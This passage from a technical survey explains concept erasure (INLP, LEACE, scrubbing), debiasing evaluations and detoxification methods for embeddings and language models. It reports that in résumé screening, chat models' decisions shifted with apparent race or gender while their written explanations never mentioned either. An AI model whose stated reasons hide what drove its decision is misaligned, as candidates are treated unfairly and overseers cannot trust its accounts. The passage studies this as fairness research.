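x′ = x − (x · v) v / ‖v‖²

makes the weighted sum zero for every word, which leaves the classifier useless. The set of vectors with a weighted sum of zero is the classifier's nullspace, hence the name iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The method then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common group.

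In the toy space, once the gender coordinate is zero, the next classifier could use the care-work coordinate. Removing that too leaves the three words with only their office-work values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. They now all point the same way, which eliminates the grouping but also the information about which jobs involve caring for people.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on the 7,500 most female and 7,500 most male words in a GloVe embedding. A linear classifier could tell the groups apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as *mother* and *father* lowered accuracy only to 80.7%. Gender was evidently spread over many directions that people would not think to list.

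INLP can also remove far more than it needs to. In a test on BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds aimed at parts of speech such as noun and verb removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on gender with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

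### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. Let X be a vector drawn from the data, and let Z be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The cross-covariance

c = E[XZ] − E[X] E[Z]

where E stands for the average over the data, has one entry per coordinate and records how that coordinate varies with the attribute. The theorem holds that no linear predictor of Z beats the best constant guess exactly when c = 0. "Beats" here refers to average loss, for any convex loss function, a class that includes squared error and the log loss commonly used to train classifiers.

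For two groups, the proof has three steps:

1. If p is the share of the data with Z = 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the average vectors of the groups, then c = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). So c is zero exactly when the two averages coincide.
2. Suppose that they do. Any linear predictor then has the same average output in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing the varied outputs within a group by their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well.
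3. Suppose instead that a constant guess is the best possible under log loss. Then the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero when all the weights are zero. That slope is E[(p − Z)X], which equals −c, so c must be zero.

A linear edit that multiplies every vector by a matrix P turns c into Pc, so it protects the attribute exactly when Pc = 0. Many edits satisfy this, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

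r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[X])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of one and different coordinates are uncorrelated. Q projects onto the direction Wc, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

LEACE therefore moves each vector along c alone. The distance depends on how strongly the whole vector predicts the attribute under linear regression.

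LEACE can remove an attribute while changing the vector less than deleting a coordinate would. Suppose a is a useful feature, z is the attribute, each is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the vector is (a, a + z). Only the second coordinate covaries with z, so hard projection sets it to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to isolate z in the second, subtracts only z, and returns (a, a), for an average squared change of 1.

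To erase part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and are already white (uncorrelated, with equal variance), conditions that real activations seldom meet.

### Non-linear classifiers and later layers

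Equal averages stop only linear classifiers, which add up weighted coordinates. Suppose one number in each vector is −1 or 1 for men and −2 or 2 for women, with both signs equally common. The average is zero for both groups, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged and no linear classifier can use it. A program that squares the number identifies the group every time. On the GloVe vectors where a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

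Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks store many concepts along linear directions, so linear erasure may remove most of the information about an attribute that a language model uses. But a model's layers also contain non-linear steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that those steps can't use the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues also conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

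A later layer can also restore what an edit removed from an earlier one. In "Maria is a nurse", an edit might remove gender from the vector for *nurse*, but the next layer can restore it using the vector for *Maria*. Voita and colleagues (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, saw this kind of recovery without any edit. In a model trained to fill in missing words, the vector at each position gradually lost information about its own word, then regained it in the top two layers. The regained information must have come from other words in the context.

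*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this directly by using INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one of BERT's layers. When that layer was among the first seven and the word was not masked, classifiers trained on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Presumably enough of the word's identity had survived for the model to recover its part of speech.

Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the previous edits had already changed, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24 bits, worse than the 2.90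 bits from guessing by word frequencies alone.

### When the attribute is correlated with something useful

Parts of speech are useful information, so removing them was bound to cause some loss. Gender and profession are correlated in real data, so removing gender from a program that predicts professions may be harder than it seems. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable within one profession, such as nursing. They therefore trained each round's classifier on data from a single profession.

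He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. Suppose that half the women in a dataset are nurses and a tenth of the men are. A good linear score for "is a nurse" might give every nurse 1 and everyone else 0. Women would then average 0.5 and men 0.1. But if the vectors are linearly protected, every linear score must have the same average for women and men. One way to achieve this is to lower all the women's scores by 0.4:

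| | Nurses | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Men | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Female nurses now score lower than male nurses, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score. The score could also distinguish nurses from others less well among women, which would harm female nurses in a different way. In general, if the attribute and the task are correlated, vectors that keep a linear signal for the task will reveal the attribute either across the whole dataset or within at least one task group.

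He and colleagues tested this on images, where the same algebra applies. In chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, an attacker who had only the vectors was worse at detecting the tube than someone who guessed from the diagnosis. The vectors would have passed an audit of the whole dataset, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers' variant of LEACE protects information about the tube within each diagnosis, but not what the diagnosis itself reveals. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in predicting the diagnosis linearly, with a similar amount of leakage within each diagnosis.

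Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried another way to keep the useful signal. Their edit removes the attribute's direction without changing the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label. They also proved that if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights), its predictions depend only on which directions the edit deleted. LEACE deletes the same directions, so the two methods give identical predictions in that case. The choice between them matters when the layers that use the vectors stay fixed, as they usually do when someone edits a finished language model.

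### Erasure that no classifier can undo

Perfect erasure means that the edited vector is statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier of any kind can recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets an upper bound on what such a vector can retain. If R is the edited version of X, then

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The left side is the information that R contains about X. The right side is the entropy of X given Z, the average number of bits needed to identify X once the attribute is known. With four equally common words, *grandmother*, *grandfather*, *aunt* and *uncle*, identifying one takes two bits. Gender accounts for one of them, so R can keep at most one bit once gender is removed. Merging *grandmother* with *grandfather*, and *aunt* with *uncle*, reaches this limit by keeping only the family relationship.

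The merger works because the word frequencies in the two groups match. If the data had many nurses among the women and few among the men, the frequencies would differ, and perfect erasure would have to discard more. Removing bias can therefore leave everything but the attribute intact only when the attribute is unrelated to everything else. This supports the finding by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues that word vectors for occupations are closely related to real employment figures.

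Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which a non-linear edit is perfect. They train one network to compress each vector and a second to reconstruct the original from the compressed version plus the attribute. If the reconstruction is exact and the compressed version is independent of the attribute, the edit removes only the attribute. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is already independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals are incompatible when it isn't, though small departures from independence did only small harm in their simulation. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal conditions.

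In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much task accuracy is lost as an attribute is erased. Their method gradually reduces a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent, and after each step they record how well classifiers can still predict the attribute and the task. On three datasets with fine-tuned BERT vectors, the best earlier methods left gender or race 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance, while the new method reduced prediction to chance. The new method also lost less task accuracy on vectors from more capable models. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only mildly with vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when the profession labels were available during erasure.

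Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model has organised its information, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can be only part of the explanation. A classifier working from vectors that are independent of gender assigns each profession to women and men at the same rates, so if the true rates differ, it must make some mistakes. A better model can reduce these mistakes only to the minimum set by the difference in true rates.

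Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also found that strong erasure often requires neutralising a large part of the space. Beyond a certain point, removing more dimensions hid little more of the attribute but made the representations much less useful for other purposes.

### Superposition

Removing a direction can damage even a concept that is statistically unrelated to the target if the model stores the two in overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features. When most features were usually absent, the networks still represented each one with a direction, which caused some interference. This arrangement, called superposition, works because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

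Suppose that a model has two dimensions and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- toxicity: (1, 0)
- slang: (−0.5, 0.87)
- medicine: (−0.5, −0.87)

The model measures a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, and treats negative results as zero. A passage containing only slang has the activation (−0.5, 0.87), which gives 1 for slang and −0.5 for each of the other features, so the model correctly detects only slang. Removing the toxicity direction sets the first number to zero and lowers the slang reading to 0.75, although the passage contained no toxicity. Subtracting the toxicity vector once, as steering does, gives (−1.5, 0.87) and raises the slang reading to 1.5. In general, moving a distance δ along feature i changes the reading of feature j by δ times the dot product of their directions.

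The result is worse for a passage with both slang and medicine, which loses both features. Its activation is the sum of the two directions, (−1, 0), and removing the toxicity direction leaves (0, 0). LEACE doesn't prevent this if the three features are independent and vary equally. The data are then already evenly spread in all directions, so whitening changes nothing and LEACE makes the same projection, apart from a constant shift.

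Real models have thousands of dimensions, so two features typically overlap much less than in this example, but these models also have far more features. Interference may be one reason why GPT2-medium became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text when Lee and colleagues subtracted its toxicity vector. The amount of interference depends on what the model learned. Elhage and colleagues found that the most important features got their own dimensions, so the training data could affect how well a developer can later remove toxicity without disturbing other features.

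*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes more precisely which features interfere with each other. It proves that in toy models that use nearly all their capacity, features fall into groups, and each group occupies its own subspace at right angles to the others. Moving along one feature therefore disturbs the other features in its group but none outside it. The proof assumes that capacity is full, and whether large language models are organised this neatly is an open question.

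## Tests on debiased models: what bias remains and what else changes

Hard debiasing seemed to work when Bolukbasi and colleagues tested it on analogies. They used the Google News embedding to generate pairs of words that differ in roughly the way *she* differs from *he*, such as *sewing* and *carpentry*, and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. After debiasing, the share of the top 150 pairs that at least half the workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The embedding's answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*, while legitimate pairs such as *ovarian cancer* and *prostate cancer* remained. Scores on standard embedding tests barely changed.

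These analogies all start from *she* and *he*, so they mostly measure what the method was built to change. The researchers reported only a few encouraging examples for associations between neutral words, such as *receptionist* and *softball*.

### Old neighbours in debiased embeddings

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) systematically examined those associations in the hard-debiased Google News embedding and in GN-GloVe, a debiased embedding that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2018. GN-GloVe's training pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, and the user then drops that coordinate. Both methods treat a word's position along the line from *she* to *he* as its gender bias.

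Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and scored the rest by their position along that line in an ordinary embedding. They then tested in three ways whether the debiased vectors still reflected those original scores. They ran k-means, which groups vectors by closeness without using labels, on the 500 most male and 500 most female words. They trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

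| Test | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers the original bias | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of original bias with neighbours' bias, whole vocabulary | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

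Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three association tests from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, using first names to represent the two genders. In both embeddings, female names were still closer to words for family and the arts, and male names to words for careers, mathematics and science. The weakest result, for science in the hard-debiased embedding, was barely statistically significant.

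So much structure survived because the edit barely changes the similarity between typical occupation words. Removing the gender direction g lowers the dot product of two neutral words w and v by (w · g)(v · g). Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that the cosine between g and 327 occupation words averaged 0.08 in absolute value. The similarity between two typical occupations therefore changes by about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, and nearly all of a word's neighbours stay the same. After the edit, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

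Not all of this clustering is stereotyping. The most male words included *rookie* and *training camp*, which a good embedding should group together as sports terms, and the most female included *bra* and *breastfeeding*. The experiments cannot distinguish these legitimate groupings from stereotyped ones. But the difference matters little for the harm that worried Gonen and Goldberg, because a program that learns from biased hiring records could use any cluster that tends to separate men's résumés from women's. They did not build such a program, so their result shows only that this kind of discrimination could happen.

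### Embedding scores and application bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether a less biased embedding makes the applications that use it fairer. They looked at two applications. The first was coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may take *she* to be the nurse. The second was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where a biased program may miss more of the abuse aimed at one group or wrongly flag more harmless posts about it.

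For each experiment, the researchers trained an embedding, measured its bias with an association test, built the application on top of it, and measured the gap in the application's precision or recall between groups. They then made the embedding less biased, or deliberately more biased, and repeated these steps, which gave them hundreds of models. To change the bias, they dropped stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or moved pairs of words such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart. They avoided projection methods because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these leave the clusters intact.

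No correlation between association scores and bias in the tasks held across all conditions. Association scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias in coreference for word2vec, the embedding method behind the Google News vectors, but none for fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words. In English hate speech detection, association scores correlated positively with the gap in recall when the researchers edited finished vectors and negatively when they changed the training text. Even before any debiasing, detectors using fastText were 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while detectors using word2vec were 4 points less precise.

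Part of this disagreement came from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measures. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with an association score of zero produced a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same sensitivity in language models, where a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset from the one used for the application. An internal score is therefore a useful guide only when it closely matches the application, in which case a developer could test the application itself.

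### What debiasing does to language quality

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on GPT-2 and three BERT-type models. Two continue training, either on text with words such as *he* and *she* swapped or with more of the network randomly switched off (dropout). INLP and SentenceDebias (a version of hard debiasing for whole sentences) project directions out of the model's representations. Self-Debias leaves the model unchanged but uses a prompt describing discriminatory text to find the words the model would then favour, and makes those words less likely in the real output.

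One of their measures of bias was StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a model three ways to complete a passage. After "our housekeeper is", the options might be *Mexican* (a stereotype), *American* (an anti-stereotype) and *computer* (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more likely than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The researchers also measured perplexity and performance on GLUE, a set of language comprehension tasks. For the small GPT-2 after gender debiasing, they found:

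| Method | Stereotype score | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| Swapped words | 64.0 | 35.3 | 74.2 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 | 73.2 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | not applicable |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 72.6 |

SentenceDebias brought the bias score closest to the ideal of 50, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity. The improvement is suspect because a model that picks at random between stereotype and anti-stereotype also scores 50, so a method can improve the score simply by making the model worse at language. Self-Debias was the most consistent method across gender, race and religion, and it reduced GPT-2's fluency only slightly. The others were less reliable beyond gender. Only two of the five methods lowered BERT's stereotype score for race.

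GLUE scores hardly changed after debiasing, but Meade and colleagues fine-tuned each model on every task before testing it. They suspect that this step let the models relearn whatever the debiasing had removed. They also warn that the bias benchmarks can reveal bias in a model but cannot show that it has none.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, argue that debiasing can avoid reducing a model's quality. They divide gender bias into a part that comes from the input vectors of words such as *doctor* and a part that comes from the layers above. Most methods change both, and the researchers attribute the loss of quality to changes in those layers. Their method changes only the input vectors. It has GPT-2 write neutral openings about each occupation that stop where *he* or *she* is a likely next word. It then adjusts the occupation's vector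 until the two pronouns are equally likely, while penalizing large changes to the vector.

In three of four sizes of GPT-2, perplexity rose only slightly, for example from 16.4 to 16.5 in the large version. In the medium version it doubled, from 18.5 to 36.9, although the upper layers were untouched. The comparison with rival methods is also hard to trust, because Liu and colleagues give a perplexity of about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the small GPT-2 after INLP, while Meade and colleagues measured 42.5. The results show that a narrow edit can leave perplexity almost unchanged. But the paper's proof shows only that the input vectors can be changed separately, and does not rule out a loss of quality from doing so. The edit also covers only occupations and two pronouns, and it sets every occupation to equal odds regardless of the share of women in it.

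### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied how chat models screen job applicants. They gave the models real résumés from information technology workers, varied the name to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

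With a simple prompt, candidates of different races and genders had nearly equal interview rates. Gaps appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer from Meta's public careers page. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Cutting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the gaps. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

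The researchers then edited the internal activations of four open-weight models. They found a race direction and a gender direction by comparing average activations for the two groups in a separate set of synthetic scenarios. At every layer and every position in the text, they set the activation along each direction to the midpoint between the groups' averages. The midpoint matters because both averages can be far from zero. If they were 40 and 44, a value of 42 would be normal for the model, but a value of 0 would be unlike any that occurred in training. When the researchers used zero instead, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

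The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) only roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

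This edit is a form of "fairness through blindness", an approach Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liked less than explicit rules. An instruction not to discriminate is such a rule, but in these tests it failed to prevent bias under realistic conditions, while the edit still worked. However, a model doesn't need to know a candidate's race or gender to screen résumés. An edited model might do worse at tasks that require this information, such as medical advice or history, and little of that would show up in an overall MMLU score.

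In hiring tests, a model's general instability can also look like prejudice. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that retrieval models, which select and rank applicants, can react as strongly to non-demographic changes as to changes of race or gender. Researchers should therefore include neutral changes for comparison. Instability is less likely to explain the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because random reactions to a name would not consistently favour the same groups.

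### Effects on other biases

A model may represent gender, race and religion in overlapping directions, so an edit aimed at one could disturb the others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested for this in ten models with one to seven billion parameters. They tried projection at one layer, projection at the last five layers, a weight edit called BiasEdit, and a prompt asking for unbiased answers. They aimed each method at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured bias on all four each time.

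Their main measure combines the stereotype score S with a coherence score L, the percentage of items on which the model prefers a sensible completion to nonsense:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 90 × 40/50, or 72. If debiasing lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 80, the score is 80 × 45/50, which is still 72, because the gain in fairness and the loss of coherence cancel out.

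The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and got significantly worse on an untargeted one in 31.5%. Interventions against racial bias lowered the average score for race by 1.7 points and for profession by 3.2. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score on its target most often, in 72.5% of runs, compared with only 35% for single-layer projection. Smaller models generally lost more coherence. Because the methods often failed on their own targets, the study is at least as much evidence that the methods are weak as that biases trade off against each other. Religion showed the largest spillovers in both directions, but StereoSet had only 78 usable items about it, so a few changed answers could shift the score substantially.

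In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) instead used preference training on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model on gender questions from the BBQ benchmark, such as whether a male or a female teacher is better. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information, while the other half include the facts needed to choose.

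Accuracy rose on average in all nine categories of bias, including the eight that the training had not targeted. When the researchers looked at ambiguous questions alone, however, accuracy on physical appearance had fallen in all three models:

| Model | Appearance, ambiguous: before | After | Appearance, facts supplied: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
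| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0). All three models improved on ambiguous questions about race. Paraschou and colleagues call the declines spillover of bias. Another possible explanation is that the models became more willing to name a person, which would lower accuracy on questions that don't give enough information to identify one and raise it on questions that do. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed the stereotype.

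Two other studies found that the benefits spread across categories of bias. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that training three small BERT-type models against gender and racial bias also improved their scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. BERT's overall stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, close to the ideal of 50, although the smallest model overshot to 46.2. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. Debiasing lowered their bias across eleven categories, but the ranking of categories from most to least biased stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.72. Age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability had the most bias both before and after debiasing.

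Reducing one bias therefore does not necessarily worsen the others. The clearest harm appeared in small models that had been edited and on questions that did not give enough information to answer. Averaging over all questions can hide this harm.

### Probes and decision tests

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was a probe that showed information about gender remained in the vectors. Karvonen and Marks tested decisions, which shows whether information changes what a model does in a particular situation. They judged their edit by interview rates, so it could pass even if race were still recoverable from the activations. The two kinds of test can disagree because a model can hold an association without acting on it.

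*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found such a case in eight recent models that were not edited for the study. The test used Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. To measure association, the researcher gave each model only a surname and asked it to divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. This measures what a model reports when prompted, not what a classifier can read from its activations. Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The gap ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A comparison with rare surnames that carry no status label showed that rarity alone did not explain the gap.

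The models then scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. In five models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three gave no consistent advantage to elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, which could easily be chance, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate. Bai and colleagues had found a stronger link in GPT-4, but their decision tasks provided little information besides a stereotype, while every profile here contained four kinds of relevant evidence.

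When an employer uses a fixed model for a known task, a decision test is a better guide than a probe, which could flag information the model never uses. But the test's result holds only for the conditions tested. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study looked fair until the prompt included a company description, so the test prompts have to closely resemble the real ones.

A probe matters more when the developer does not control how the model or embedding is used. Someone who downloads an embedding or an open-weight model may train a new classifier on its vectors, which can use any information they still contain. Gonen and Goldberg needed only 1,000 labelled words to recover most of the original bias. Probes also matter when the aim is to conceal an attribute, because debiasing has then failed if the attribute can be recovered, even if no decision changes.

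## Output tests on detoxified models: toxicity, fluency and minority dialects

Researchers test a detoxified model by generating text with it and counting how often the output is abusive. This takes thousands of samples, too many for people to read, so most studies since 2020 have used a classifier to do the counting. Developers have used the same kind of classifier to detoxify the models, and its errors about minority dialects have carried over to the models.

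### RealToxicityPrompts and its classifier

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences of English web text. They took equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, a model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and a classifier scores each one for toxicity from 0 to 1.

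The test produces two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both depend on the worst of the 25 continuations, so a model can do badly on them even if it seldom produces toxic text. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on prompts that were not themselves toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance that any one continuation is toxic would produce that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48. The other four models in the study, including GPT-3, scored between 0.44 and 0.60.

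The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that originally helped websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the abuse is, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments. The correlation was 0.83 on 100 web documents but only 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2, the kind of text the classifier grades in the test.

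Despite this, Perspective became the field's standard tool. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to grade or probe language models, and 29 used it to filter training data.

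Jigsaw also retrained the classifier from time to time without giving users fixed versions. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%. The same update changed the ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone has rescored the old outputs. Rescoring will no longer be possible after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that a fixed record remains.

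### Further training and guided decoding

The simplest method is to continue training the model on text that the classifier rates as harmless. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 web documents, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered it only to 0.43, since text can be abusive without containing any of them.

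Other methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene as it generates text. PPLM (plug and play language models) attaches a toxicity classifier to the model's internal activations. Before choosing each token, it calculates and applies the small change to the activations that would most reduce the predicted toxicity. This lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 0.17, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2.

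GeDi, another method of this kind, uses a smaller language model to estimate how likely the text is to be toxic after each possible next token, and adjusts the main model's probabilities accordingly. Output filtering is a cruder method that generates several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half the annotators had. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If z is the main model's score for a token, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, the method replaces z with

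z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that a passage begins "My neighbour is a complete" and that only three words can follow. With α = 2:

| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *idiot* | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 51% | 3% |
| *stranger* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 31% | 37% |
| *gentleman* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 19% | 60% |

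The expert and the anti-expert assign equal values to *stranger*, so its score stays the same. Its probability rises only because the probability of *idiot* has fallen so much.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.52 to 0.13. GeDi lowered it to 0.22 and further training lowered it to 0.36. The researchers measured fluency as the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32 with DExperts, 31 with further training and 60 with GeDi. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that roughly matched GeDi. DExperts needs only the main model's output scores, so it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through OpenAI's interface.

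In this study, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.520 to 0.518. Liu and colleagues had retrained its classifier for a larger model, and PPLM may need careful tuning each time. This result is a reason not to rank methods by a single paper.

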